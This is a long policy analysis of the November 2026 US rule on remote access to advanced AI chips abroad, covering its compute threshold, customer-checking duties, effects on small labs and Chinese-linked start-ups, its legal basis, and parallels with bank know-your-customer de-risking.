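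In July 2026, the US Commerce Department relaxed its export controls on the United Arab Emirates. Hawkins (2026) reported in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* that the change would let the Emirati government obtain a wide range of sensitive technology, including AI chips, without a license. Varghese reported in *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* that the change was expected to speed up AI and infrastructure projects.

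Four months later, Commerce appears to have changed its policy. Holland & Knight report that the November 2026 rule requires a license to send advanced chips to the Emirates, except for transactions involving only certain preapproved entities. The opening summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), does not mention this requirement. It lists only Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries newly subject to licensing.

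If the firm's account is right, a preapproved data center can buy more chips without waiting for a license, while a new competitor has to apply for one. A small lab that rents computing power by the hour would probably not count as a party to the chip purchase and so would not need approval. But it would have good reason to choose a preapproved operator, because the operator's chip supply is more secure. A lab that bought its own chips to install in the same building could need a license.

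It is also unclear what companies must promise to get preapproval. If they must promise to check their customers, those checks will become terms in tenants' contracts, as they would have under the 2024 program.

### Vetting sites or vetting shipments

The main argument for vetting data centers is that the risk continues after delivery. Through a shipment license, officials can examine the buyer and the planned use before the chips leave, but they learn little about who will rent the chips two years later. A data center's billing records show who is renting them, and regular reports would let Commerce notice when the customers changed. Inspectors could also check the reports against the machines and logs on site, which is harder when an exporter certifies everything from a distance.

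Site approval can help small labs too. The operator files the application, and its tenants get access to chips they might never have obtained a license to buy. If the operator can add machines without waiting for Commerce, a lab that needs 200 more chips for the last month of a project has a better chance of getting them. Commerce justified the 2024 program partly by saying it would make exports quick and reliable.

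The benefits depend on the operator getting approved, which is considerably easier for large companies. They already employ security and export-control staff, and writing the plans costs about as much for 2,000 chips as for 200,000. The review committee considered an applicant's past compliance and its relationships with other companies, which are harder for a new business to demonstrate. The operator also needed its government to negotiate assurances with the United States. A government would presumably do that sooner for a national champion than for a small GPU cloud.

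The request for a list of potential customers similarly favors established tenants, because an operator can name a bank or telecom company it has served for years and describe its business, but cannot name a lab that has not yet been founded. The 2024 program did not prohibit operators from taking new customers, but they would have had to explain an unfamiliar name in the next report.

Resellers were a weakness of the program for the government. Under the rule, data centers had to report their customers, but not expressly their customers' customers. An intermediary like Megaspeed in Malaysia could have appeared in a report as one large tenant, with the developers that used its chips described only in general terms. Commerce could have required more in an individual operator's letter. If it had, two companies would have checked a small lab renting through a reseller, and the lab would not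 have had access to the letter that explained why.

Commerce could have made the system fairer to small tenants by publishing a standard set of conditions and letting operators report customers below a certain size only as totals. Publishing the conditions would have weakened security little, since operators' contracts would have revealed many of them anyway. The size threshold would have been riskier, because a company from a restricted country could have split its work among several small accounts. Operators could have checked for this by comparing owners and payment details across accounts, but they would then have had to collect much of the same information from every small lab.

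## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to chips

The data-center authorizations let Commerce influence tenants only where an operator needed Commerce's permission to buy chips. Elsewhere, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an H100 could apparently still rent one. On November 16, 2026, Commerce released a Bureau of Industry and Security rule to stop this, titled *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. It took effect when it was published on November 19. It is an interim final rule, so companies must follow it while Commerce collects comments until January 19, 2027.

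The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center abroad that gives companies from restricted countries access to a large amount of computing power. The restricted countries are Macau and 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The requirement is an end-use control, which means it depends on what the chips will be used for and for whom, regardless of where they are. The official text uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would write AI.

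Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen before. The law firm WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule. Commerce still has to decide the license applications and pursue violations.

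### Why Chinese companies rented in Southeast Asia

The 2023 control on sales to companies from restricted countries applies to chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. The regulation did not specify whether this included chips that a Chinese company rented in a Malaysian data center, and many companies assumed that it did not. National Law Review (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the biggest importers of American AI chips, partly to supply computing power to China over the internet and probably also because some chips were sent on to China.

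Epoch AI, a research group, tracks overseas data centers linked to Chinese tenants. About 94% of their computing power is at three sites in Johor, and most of the rest is at an Oracle site in Batam, Indonesia, according to ChinaTalk. By ChinaTalk's count, the Johor and Batam sites together added the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s between January and October 2026.

### The 12 million TPP threshold

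A seller needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to restricted-country companies. National Law Review worked out how much hardware that is:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
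| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s (GB300 NVL72) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

At 40% utilization, any of these groups of chips performs about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. That is around 2% of the 10^26 threshold in Biden's executive order, and enough to train a model with 26 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The rule therefore affects projects far smaller than those SB 1047 or the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights would have covered.

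The threshold is based on the number of chips, not how long the customer uses them. Under a literal reading, a Chinese start-up that rented 800 H100s for one day, for about $86,000 at Nebius's rate, would take the data center over the limit, but one that rented 700 for two years would not.

The rule also appears to add up the chips rented by all restricted-country customers at a data center. If ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, already rents 720 H100s there, a Chinese start-up that wants 50 more would push the total over the limit. The operator could then refuse the start-up, which might never learn the reason.

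Separate sites count together if they are "linked data centers", which share work and copy data over a network as a single unit. The link can be purely digital. Most clouds with several sites move work between them, so an operator may have to add up its restricted-country customers across a whole region. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests such operators consider keeping computing power for restricted-country customers separate from the rest.

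No license exceptions apply, and Commerce will review each application case by case. ChinaTalk reports that Commerce has not stated what factors it will weigh and expects about a hundred more applications a year.

The rule does not cover data centers inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. A Chinese start-up can therefore rent 2,000 H100s in Virginia without anyone needing a license under this rule, while the same rental in Finland would require one. This is odd for a rule about Chinese access to American chips, and ChinaTalk expects Commerce to address it.

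### Work done for someone else

The rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a restricted-country company. According to Holland & Knight, Commerce's explanatory text applies the rule to a data center whose customer has no Chinese owner but trains or helps train models for a Chinese company, or supplies models to one.

This could affect small developers that don't think of themselves as connected to China. A ten-person lab in Berlin might rent 1,000 H100s in Norway, train a translation model and license it to a retailer in Hangzhou. The data center may then be providing computing power "for" a Chinese company, even though the lab is German. If the lab only sold access over the internet, it is unclear whether that would count as providing a model. It is also unclear whether all 1,000 chips count or only the share used for the Hangzhou contract.

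A published model raises a similar problem because Chinese companies can download it, and the lab may know that many do. A sensible reading of the rule would require a more direct relationship than a download, but a cautious data center might still ask about downloads.

### What happens when a data center does not answer

As under the January 2024 proposal, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it. This rule goes further by requiring a chip seller to get information from the data center about how it checks its customers, and to be able to show that information to Commerce. If the data center refuses or is unable to provide enough, Commerce presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. The seller must then resolve the doubt before going ahead without a license.

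The checks must establish whether any customer is under the "direct or indirect ownership or control" of people or companies in the restricted countries. Commerce set no minimum ownership percentage, whereas the January 2024 proposal for American cloud providers counted anyone who owned at least 25% or had substantial control.

This chain of questions also makes it hard for tenants to withhold information. The seller asks the data center, which has to ask its tenants. If one tenant keeps its investors confidential, the data center may be unable to answer the seller fully and could lose its next delivery of chips. It would usually lose much less by dropping the tenant. This applies in allied countries too, and even to tenants with no Chinese connection, because the data center cannot know whether a tenant has one until it asks.

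Cloud customers will probably face questions like those in Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026): who ultimately benefits from the work, where the customer's ultimate parent company is, and whether an intermediary is training models for someone else. A large developer has lawyers to answer these questions, but a start-up with venture funds among its shareholders may not know who invested in those funds, and the funds may have agreed to keep their investors' names confidential.

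Commerce can also inform an individual company by letter that it needs a license to send particular items to a particular recipient. The letter goes to the supplier, so a tenant might notice only that its data center has stopped expanding.

### Chips already in place

The rule also applies after delivery. If a data center starts to provide more than 12 million TPP to restricted-country companies, Commerce treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips within the country, which requires authorization. Whoever possesses the chips is responsible for getting that authorization, even a company that had no part in importing them. WilmerHale notes that the rule has no exception for data centers run by American companies.

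According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a seller that ships chips without a license must tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted use needs Commerce's authorization, and that the recipient must follow Commerce's know-your-customer guidance. An operator would have good reason to pass this warning on to tenants in its contracts and to ask them to report changes in ownership.

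Data centers that already served restricted-country companies above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, or until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". A data center that applies promptly could still miss the deadline if Commerce is slow to issue the license. ChinaTalk describes Commerce's licensing as very slow and getting slower. A Chinese lab in the middle of a training run would have no control over the application or the timing.

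The only exception is for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products, services or content, such as the videos in a social media feed. The data center may provide computing power above the threshold without a license if the computing power is used only for such a system and the exporter reports the arrangement to Commerce. Systems that generate new content do not qualify.

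The exception mostly helps large internet companies and does not benefit start-up labs that train language models. ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a technology company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. The exception is also hard to enforce, because the same chips can be used to rank videos and train a chatbot, and operators cannot normally see what their customers run. Chris McGuire warned on a ChinaTalk podcast that a broad interpretation would turn the exception into a huge loophole.

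### Licenses for five countries

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. Commerce considers chips sent to these countries more likely than normal to be diverted, and it can add other countries to the list. When reviewing applications, it will consider how well each country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American officials.

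The requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. In that case, the supplier must report every month on the chips, the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination and any additional end users. The exemption covers only this country-based requirement, so an American cloud company in Singapore still has to watch how much it rents to Chinese customers.

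For a small developer in these countries, buying chips has become much harder than renting them. A Brazilian lab now appears to need a license to buy even one server with eight H100s, whereas the Diffusion Rule would have let it buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. The lab can still rent from an American cloud, which can add chips without waiting for Commerce, while a competing Brazilian cloud has to apply first. The country requirement could therefore move small labs toward the biggest providers even if Commerce approves nearly every application.

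Commerce has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion, using measures such as import restrictions and a lower status in the export rules. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Both the US and Malaysian governments may therefore take an interest in the machines that tenants in Johor use.

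### A Singapore start-up with a Chinese parent

A twenty-person start-up in Singapore, wholly owned by a company in Shenzhen, might want to rent 1,000 H100s from a Singapore cloud for 60 days. This would cost about $6.5 million at Nebius's rate.

Under the new rule, as under the 2023 control, the start-up's status depends on where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, not on where the start-up itself is located. Once it has named its parent, nothing else it could prove would remove the license requirement.

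The 1,000 chips total 15.8 million TPP, so a license is required. If the cloud provider has not yet bought the chips, the seller has to apply. If the chips are already installed and the cloud provider wants to rent them to the start-up, the cloud provider has to apply. The start-up is not the applicant in either case, but it can describe its project in the hope that this helps.

The start-up could also ask for less computing power. With 700 H100s it would use 11.1 million TPP, which leaves room under the new threshold for only 57 more H100s for all the cloud's other customers from restricted countries. The cloud would also have to be fairly large, because Commerce says that the 2023 control already applies when a Chinese company is the main remote user of a data center, with more than half its computing power. If the cloud had only 1,000 chips, the start-up would be using 70% of them, and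 the seller would have needed a license even though the new threshold was not crossed.

Buying the 700 chips would be no easier, because the 2023 control requires a license to sell even a single H100 to a subsidiary of a Chinese company.

### The same start-up with only a Chinese investor

If two founders who live in Singapore instead owned 80% of the company, and a Beijing venture fund owned 20% and had a seat on the board, the start-up would not meet the definition of a restricted-country company, because its headquarters would be in Singapore and it would have no Chinese parent. It could therefore rent 1,000 H100s, or 10,000, with no license for remote access.

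But the data center still has to find out about the fund, because the required checks cover any direct or indirect ownership or control. Law firms read the consequences differently. National Law Review describes the covered customers only by the location of their headquarters or ultimate parent. According to Holland & Knight, the rule's note on customer checks appears to extend "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) goes further, describing the license requirement as covering companies "owned or controlled" by people in the restricted countries.

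The narrower reading fits the quoted text better, and a 20% stake probably would not count as owning or controlling the company on any of these readings. A board seat makes this less certain, especially if the fund can veto budgets or appointments. The start-up would need to show the data center its share register, its shareholder agreement and the voting rights of each class of shares. A founder's move to Shanghai could also matter, since the checks cover people located in China as well as Chinese companies. For US export purposes, China includes Hong Kong, so a Hong Kong fund raises the same questions as one in Beijing.

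| | Chinese parent | Chinese investor with 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted-country company? | Yes | Probably not |
| What the start-up tells the data center | Its parent, the chips it needs, the purpose of the work | All owners, their voting and veto rights, where they are, and whom it trains models for |
| What the data center tells the chip seller | That it serves such a company, and on what scale | How it checked the ownership and what it found |
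| What Commerce receives | A license application from the seller or operator | Nothing routinely, but the seller must be able to produce the records |
| Who can refuse | Commerce, the seller or the data center | The seller or the data center |

The company with only an investor is in a better legal position, but its task is more open-ended. As far as is known, Commerce offers no certificate that the company could show to each new provider. If a data center turns the company away because it is too hard to check, there is no Commerce decision for the company to challenge.

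The start-up's status could also change with its customers. If the Beijing fund introduces it to a Chinese retailer and it trains a model for that retailer, the data center may then be providing computing power "for" a Chinese company. Start-ups commonly find early customers through their investors, so this would not be unusual.

### Does Commerce have this authority?

Commerce advised in a January 2009 opinion that renting out computing power is not an export, and it reaffirmed this advice in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The firm thinks the new rule narrows this advice considerably but does not completely overturn it.

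Commerce calls the rule a "logical extension" of its existing controls. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) summarizes the security argument for the rule, which is that companies from restricted countries could use rented chips to speed up work on weapons of mass destruction, attack critical infrastructure or shift the military balance. The rule attaches the license to the chips. Commerce has long decided whether to allow a shipment based on how the buyer will use it, and on this view remote access is one more use.

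That argument works better for a future delivery than for a data center that bought its chips legally and has rented them to the same Chinese customer ever since. Nothing is crossing a border, and the use has not changed, so it is hard to see what "transfer" the operator would need permission for. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify the prohibition from which these 90-day licenses would give relief. The stated consequence of not having a license is trouble with future exports, which Commerce can impose without settling which prohibition, if any, applies.

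In the rule's explanatory text, Commerce argues that the 2023 control on chips "for an entity" in a restricted country always covered data centers where such a company was the exclusive or primary remote user. It advises companies that violated the control to disclose this voluntarily. If Commerce is right, some of the Johor deals may have been illegal from the start.

Lawyers are skeptical. National Law Review mocks the idea that a prohibition existed for three years without companies noticing, and Morrison Foerster calls Commerce's assertions about past projects contestable. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access. But companies had some warning. In May 2025, Commerce issued guidance that quietly widened its controls on infrastructure-as-a-service providers, according to Miller & Chevalier's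 *Trade Compliance Flash*. Other guidance that month told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 7,000 H100s. So a provider that signed a Chinese tenant in early 2024 had much better grounds to rely on the old advice than one that signed in 2026.

Commerce's support for the Remote Access Security Act also weakens its case. The bill would let Commerce restrict foreign adversaries' remote access to technologies such as AI chips through the cloud. Congress described the bill as expanding Commerce's authority, which suggests that existing law did not clearly go this far. An agency can ask for clearer powers without conceding that it lacks them, but Commerce's support for the bill would be awkward to explain in court.

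The bill had some support from both parties but had not become law when Commerce issued the rule. Congress had not granted the authority through other legislation either, such as the Cloud Security Act or an amendment to the annual defense bill. If Congress granted it later, the rule would have a stronger legal basis from then on, but this might not settle whether the 2023 control covered earlier rentals. Commerce is not known to have changed the rule since December 1, and Buchanan's note of December 3 describes it as issued in November.

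A small lab has few ways to take part in this dispute. It can file a comment, and Commerce could use the final version of the rule to answer the questions that affect small labs most: how to count shared chips, what level of ownership matters, and what "for" means. Suing would be expensive. Data-center operators and chip sellers have the most money at stake, but they also need Commerce's goodwill for their next license.

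### Megaspeed and the canceled leases

Much of the pressure for the rule came from the scandal around Megaspeed, the intermediary that was due to rent space from Bridge Data Centres in Malaysia. According to ChinaTalk, Commerce and the Justice Department have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reported that Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned days before the rule came out, amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed. ChinaTalk reports that President Trump then successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, and that the scandal remains unresolved.

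Megaspeed shows why Commerce wanted sellers to look beyond their direct customers. The space it was due to rent from Bridge could have powered about 49,000 H100s, more than 60 times the new threshold. Under the rule, a seller would have to find out who would use the chips. It might not get a truthful answer, because the checks depend on what the intermediary chooses to disclose. ChinaTalk notes that capacity already reaches Chinese firms through companies that look harmless.

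The most visible disruptions so far involve large companies, and the rental rule did not cause them:

- Oracle canceled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent, the Chinese internet company, after US officials raised concerns. This was in early November, before Commerce released the rule.
- Commerce returned applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for 1.12 million H200s without acting on them. The companies wanted these chips for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, so this was a decision about purchases.
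- TSMC and Samsung have started to pause shipments of chips to ByteDance, Baidu and some phone makers, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites. That is a response to a separate part of the rule, on chips that Chinese companies design and have made abroad.

There is still no public evidence of how the rule has affected Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax or DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese start-up labs. None of them is known to have lost a rental contract because of it. Data centers that already serve them above the threshold have until February 17, so any cut-offs may not have happened yet.

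Labs of this kind probably depend on rented or smuggled chips. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that four Chinese labs had trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies cannot legally buy. The smaller labs may also be in a weaker position than ByteDance or Tencent when licenses are scarce. An operator will probably put its effort into its largest tenant's application and has little reason to let a start-up use up the last of an unlicensed allowance.

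They could instead rent chips in the United States for as long as the rule does not cover it, use Huawei's chips, or share the computing power that Chinese clouds have in China. None of these easily replaces a large Blackwell cluster, and renting from an American data center would put their training runs within reach of the US government.

### How much delay the rule could cause

ChinaTalk has tried to estimate the rule's effect on Chinese AI. It measures delay as how much later the computing power available to Chinese firms reaches a given level because of the rule. If they would have reached that level in March without the rule but reach it in June under the rule, the delay is three months.

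The estimate starts from how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, which ChinaTalk puts at about a fifth of China's total supply in November 2026. Rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than domestic ones, so they make up about a third of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models, the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s. These figures are uncertain. ChinaTalk calls them illustrative, and in April it used an earlier model to estimate that rentals made up more than a third of the total supply.

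The effect then depends on what share of this rented computing power the rule actually stops, which ChinaTalk calls its reach. For each additional 10 percentage points, the model adds a little more than a month of delay by the end of 2028. Reach depends in turn on how much the rule legally covers, how many licenses Commerce approves and how much leaks through anyway. A simple way to combine them is

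reach = share covered × (1 − share approved) × (1 − share leaked)

In an invented example, if the rule covers 95% of rented computing power, Commerce licenses a fifth of that, and a quarter of the remainder leaks, the reach is 57% and the delay is a bit over six months. If Commerce licenses three-fifths instead, the reach falls to about 29% and the delay to a little over three months. Commerce's decisions on perhaps a hundred applications a year could therefore change the result as much as anything in the text of the rule.

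ChinaTalk thinks the rule legally covers nearly all the visible rented computing power used for frontier work, but it has doubts about enforcement, leakage and the exception for recommender systems. Uncertainty over the rule's reach accounts for about half the spread in its results. The delay also depends on how fast Chinese rentals would have grown without the rule. SemiAnalysis had predicted that overseas leasing by large Chinese cloud companies would double by 2029 to almost 4 gigawatts. If they would have rented less than that, the rule would take less away.

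ChinaTalk expects Chinese labs to trail American ones by less in capability than in computing power. Chinese labs can learn from methods that others have already tested, or train their models on the outputs of American ones. They would still need chips to serve those models to users, and the threshold is low enough to cover many such deployments.

The model is little help in judging how the rule affects the smallest developers, because it counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. A Chinese start-up that rents 1,000 H100s abroad is over the rule's threshold, but losing all of them would not change ChinaTalk's estimate of the national delay.

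## What customer-identification duties did in banking

The November 2026 rule gives a data center good reason to drop a tenant whose investors it cannot trace, even if the tenant has done nothing wrong. Banks have faced a similar choice for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. Egan and Heim took their know-your-customer scheme for compute providers from banks, and BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, explains how cloud companies could adapt banks' checks to monitor AI developers.

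Banks check customers to keep out money launderers, terrorists and people under sanctions, but sometimes they drop a whole class of customers instead. The US Treasury calls this de-risking and defines it as restricting or ending business "indiscriminately with broad classes of customers" rather than managing specific risks, according to Orrick's *Treasury announces strategy to address financial institution de-risking* (2023). In 2014, for example, Standard Chartered told thousands of small businesses in the United Arab Emirates that it would close their accounts within a month, according to the South China Morning Post's *Financial Stability Board chronicles the demise of correspondent banking*.

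### Why a bank drops a customer it does not suspect

A bank that cares only about profit keeps an account if

margin > checking cost + (probability of a violation × penalty)

The margin is what the account earns in a year after ordinary running costs. The penalty includes the fine, legal costs and lost business.

*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) describes how a bank decides how much to spend on checking customers. Spending more makes a violation less likely to cost the bank money, so the bank looks for the amount of checking that minimizes the combined cost of checks and expected penalties. When regulators call a class of customers risky, the expected penalty rises at every level of checking. The bank has to check more, and some accounts stop making money.

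Collin and colleagues cite a British bank's estimate that enhanced checks could add £7,000 to £20,000 to the cost of an account that normally costs no more than £2,400 to maintain. Suppose the enhanced checks cost £10,000 a year, the chance of a violation is 1 in 10,000, and the penalty is £20 million.

| | Large account | Small account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly revenue | £200,000 | £8,000 |
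| Margin after £2,400 of running costs | £197,600 | £5,600 |
| Enhanced checks | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Expected penalty | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left over | £185,600 | −£6,400 |

The bank would drop the small customer even if there were no chance of a violation, because the checks alone cost more than the account earns. It would keep the large customer until the chance of a violation reached about 1 in 107, more than 90 times the small customer's risk. The revenue and risk figures are invented, and large customers can also cause larger violations. Still, when checks cost about the same for every customer, a customer's size can matter more than its risk in the bank's decision to keep or drop it.

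Penalties rose sharply in 2014, when US authorities fined the French bank BNP Paribas $8.9 billion for violating sanctions. *Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) reports that the bank had set aside only $1.1 billion and that the previous record fine was $1.9 billion. Collin and colleagues cite an estimate that damage to a company's reputation costs it over seven times as much as the fine itself.

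### Did the checks cause the withdrawals?

Most of the research is about correspondent banks, which hold accounts for other banks, usually foreign ones, and make international payments for them. Rice and von Peter (2020), in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, counted them using data from SWIFT, the network that carries most international payment messages. The number of active correspondents fell by 20% between 2011 and 2018, even though the value of payments rose. Their article appeared in the journal of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is unrelated to the Commerce Department bureau with the same initials. A November 2025 speech published by the BIS charts the decline through 2022.

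Surveys of banks do not clearly show why this happened. In one that Rice and von Peter cite, about 40% of banks said they had ended relationships because of a change in business strategy, and 22% because of compliance or reputation. About a third said the relationships were no longer profitable, because of the required checks or for other economic reasons, which mixes the two explanations.

World Bank surveys also don't show how many correspondent relationships would have survived without the cost of customer checks. Nearly 75% of international banks reported a decline in these relationships, according to TXF's *Why are banks withdrawing from correspondent banking?* (2016). Over 60% of large international banks named that cost as a driver, according to Collin and colleagues.

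Borchert and colleagues surveyed the local banks that had relied on these services, and 91 banks in 28 economies answered. The most common explanation, given by 37%, was that the business was too small to justify the cost of additional checks. Another 32% cited stricter enforcement of money-laundering rules, and only 3% cited weaker demand from their own customers. This is decent evidence that falling demand was not the main cause, though the local banks were explaining decisions that other banks had made.

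Rice and von Peter also found that countries international monitors had repeatedly listed as high-risk lost about 20 percentage points more of their correspondents than others, while growing economies lost fewer. So the banks were at least partly responding to risk, as the rules intended. But Rice and von Peter call this analysis preliminary, and it cannot show what would have happened without the rules.

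Collin and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of regulation. They studied the "greylist" of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering. Banks are expected to be more careful with a listed country, but the listing does not forbid payments to it. The study used monthly SWIFT data from 2004 to mid-2014 to compare payments before and after each listing, adjusting for worldwide changes and each country's own trend. A general fall in bank profits would therefore not explain the result.

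Listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments, with no consistent change in the number they sent. Payments did not drop significantly before the listings, so an earlier event is less likely to have caused the fall. However, the fall was not concentrated in payments from countries with strict enforcement, where banks should have had the most to fear, which does not fit the theory well. The study also measured payments rather than closed accounts, so it does not show how much of the decline came from de-risking.

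In the Federal Reserve paper *Clean Money, High Costs?*, Stebunovs (2025) found that money-laundering risk affected the cost of international payments more in advanced economies with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement. This pattern is closer to what the formula predicts.

The US Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking concluded that "profitability is the primary factor", as quoted by Thomson Reuters. The law firm Davis Polk objected that the strategy downplayed the government's own role, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* (2023) mainly criticizes the strategy for explaining too little about causes. This disagreement is partly about wording. The small account in the example above loses money only because of the checks, so it is both "unprofitable" and "too expensive to check". The strategy's finding does not show how many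 accounts would be profitable if the checks were cheaper, which is what matters for policy.

### What happened to the customers

Borchert and colleagues also provide the best evidence on the harm. They combined surveys of 23 banks in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey with the locations of the banks' branches and the accounts of nearby exporters. They compared exporters in towns where a bank had lost a correspondent with similar exporters in towns where no bank had. The sample contained 23,751 firms.

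| Outcome in affected towns | Early effect | Later effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a firm exports | 3.8 percentage points lower in the first year | 35.2 points lower after four years |
| Export revenue | No clear effect at first | 53% lower after two years |
| Number of employees | 3.3% lower within a year | 11.8% lower after four years |

These effects are very large, and I would trust their direction more than their exact size. The main method showed similar export trends in the two groups of firms beforehand, but an alternative method showed a small difference. The estimates that instead link firms to their own main banks are based on 5,441 affected firms in the first year but only 1,422 four years later.

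Many firms evidently could not just switch banks, since the estimates cover whole towns, including customers of banks that kept their correspondents. In a later version, forthcoming in the *Review of Financial Studies*, Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues report that small and medium-sized firms suffered especially and that some firms closed. In an earlier policy brief, *How the Withdrawal of Global Correspondent Banks Hurts Emerging Europe*, Borchert, de Haas and colleagues estimated that export growth was 6 to 8 percentage points lower in countries where many correspondents had left.

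The study controls for local credit conditions to separate them from the loss of banking services. These controls do not separate service withdrawals caused by customer checks from those caused by low profits. For that, the study relies on the timing of the enforcement wave and the survey of local banks.

Companies that send migrants' money home have also lost accounts. Treasury found that small and medium-sized money services businesses were among the customers banks dropped most often, according to Orrick. Collin and colleagues cite reports, including one from the World Bank, that many such companies lost accounts in the United States, Britain and Australia. In June 2018, GAO testified that firms sending money to Haiti, Liberia, Nepal and Somalia had reported the same problem. Surveys like these record who lost an account but provide little evidence of what the bank would have done under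 lighter rules.

GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018) looked at American banks near the Mexican border, where much legitimate business resembles money laundering. Produce importers, for example, wire money to Mexican farmers, who immediately withdraw it in cash to pay their workers. GAO surveyed 406 banks, including all 115 that operated in the border region, about accounts they had closed between 2014 and 2016. The weighted response rate was 46.5%.

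An estimated 80% of the border banks had closed accounts for reasons related to money-laundering risk. The same share had limited or refused accounts for high-risk customers because those customers drew extra attention from regulators, which GAO thought could indicate de-risking. Both estimates have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. More than 70% of the banks had closed the accounts of small businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants and used-car dealers.

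Many closures followed specific warnings, so they were not de-risking in GAO's sense. About 93% of the border banks said they had closed accounts after reporting suspicious activity to the government. But three of the 19 banks GAO interviewed generally closed an account automatically after a set number of reports, from one to four. US law forbids banks to tell customers about these reports, so customers cannot correct mistakes in them.

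Two very large banks accounted for most of the account closures that banks reported for 2016, and those closures amounted to less than half a percent of the two banks' accounts. Most customers kept their accounts, but a customer in an unpopular category could have serious trouble.

There is less evidence that the checks reduced crime. In *No Country for Dirty Money?*, Lee, Fracassi and Roukny used the staggered dates of FATF's country evaluations to estimate the effects of stronger standards. They found that trade between countries fell by 4%, mostly in goods that launderers prefer, while foreign direct investment rose by 8%. Some of the lost trade may have been criminal, which the standards were meant to reduce. Detection of money laundering increased by 37%, but they found no measurable effect on fraud, drug trafficking or human trafficking. If decades of bank checks have had so little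 visible effect on the underlying crimes, checks on cloud customers may not prevent dangerous training runs.

### Operation Choke Point and the fair banking order

Government pressure on banks can affect customers without any new rule. In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, which investigated banks and payment processors that handled money for suspected fraudsters. Many of the merchants were payday lenders, which make small, expensive, short-term loans. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many banks, had separately published a list of merchant types it associated with higher risk, which included gun sellers and coin dealers as well as payday lenders.

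Critics said officials were using banks to shut down legal businesses they disliked. A gun shop that lost its account was not charged with anything and got no hearing. Defenders replied that the Justice Department was pursuing banks that ignored clear signs of fraud. In January 2014, for instance, Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle claims over payments it had processed.

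The FDIC withdrew its list in 2014. The following year its inspector general found no evidence that the agency had used the list to target banks, but reported that some bank executives had taken it as discouragement from serving those merchants. I find this more worrying for small cloud customers than a deliberate campaign would be, because a list of examples was enough to make some banks think whole categories of customers were unwelcome. The Justice Department said in August 2017 that the operation was over.

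President Trump's executive order of August 7, 2025, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, responded to the same complaint. It told bank regulators to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance and to look for banks that had refused customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business. Supporters argue that the reputation standard is so vague that regulators can use it against anyone. Opponents say banks need discretion to refuse customers, and that the order itself applies political pressure through banks, this time to keep accounts open.

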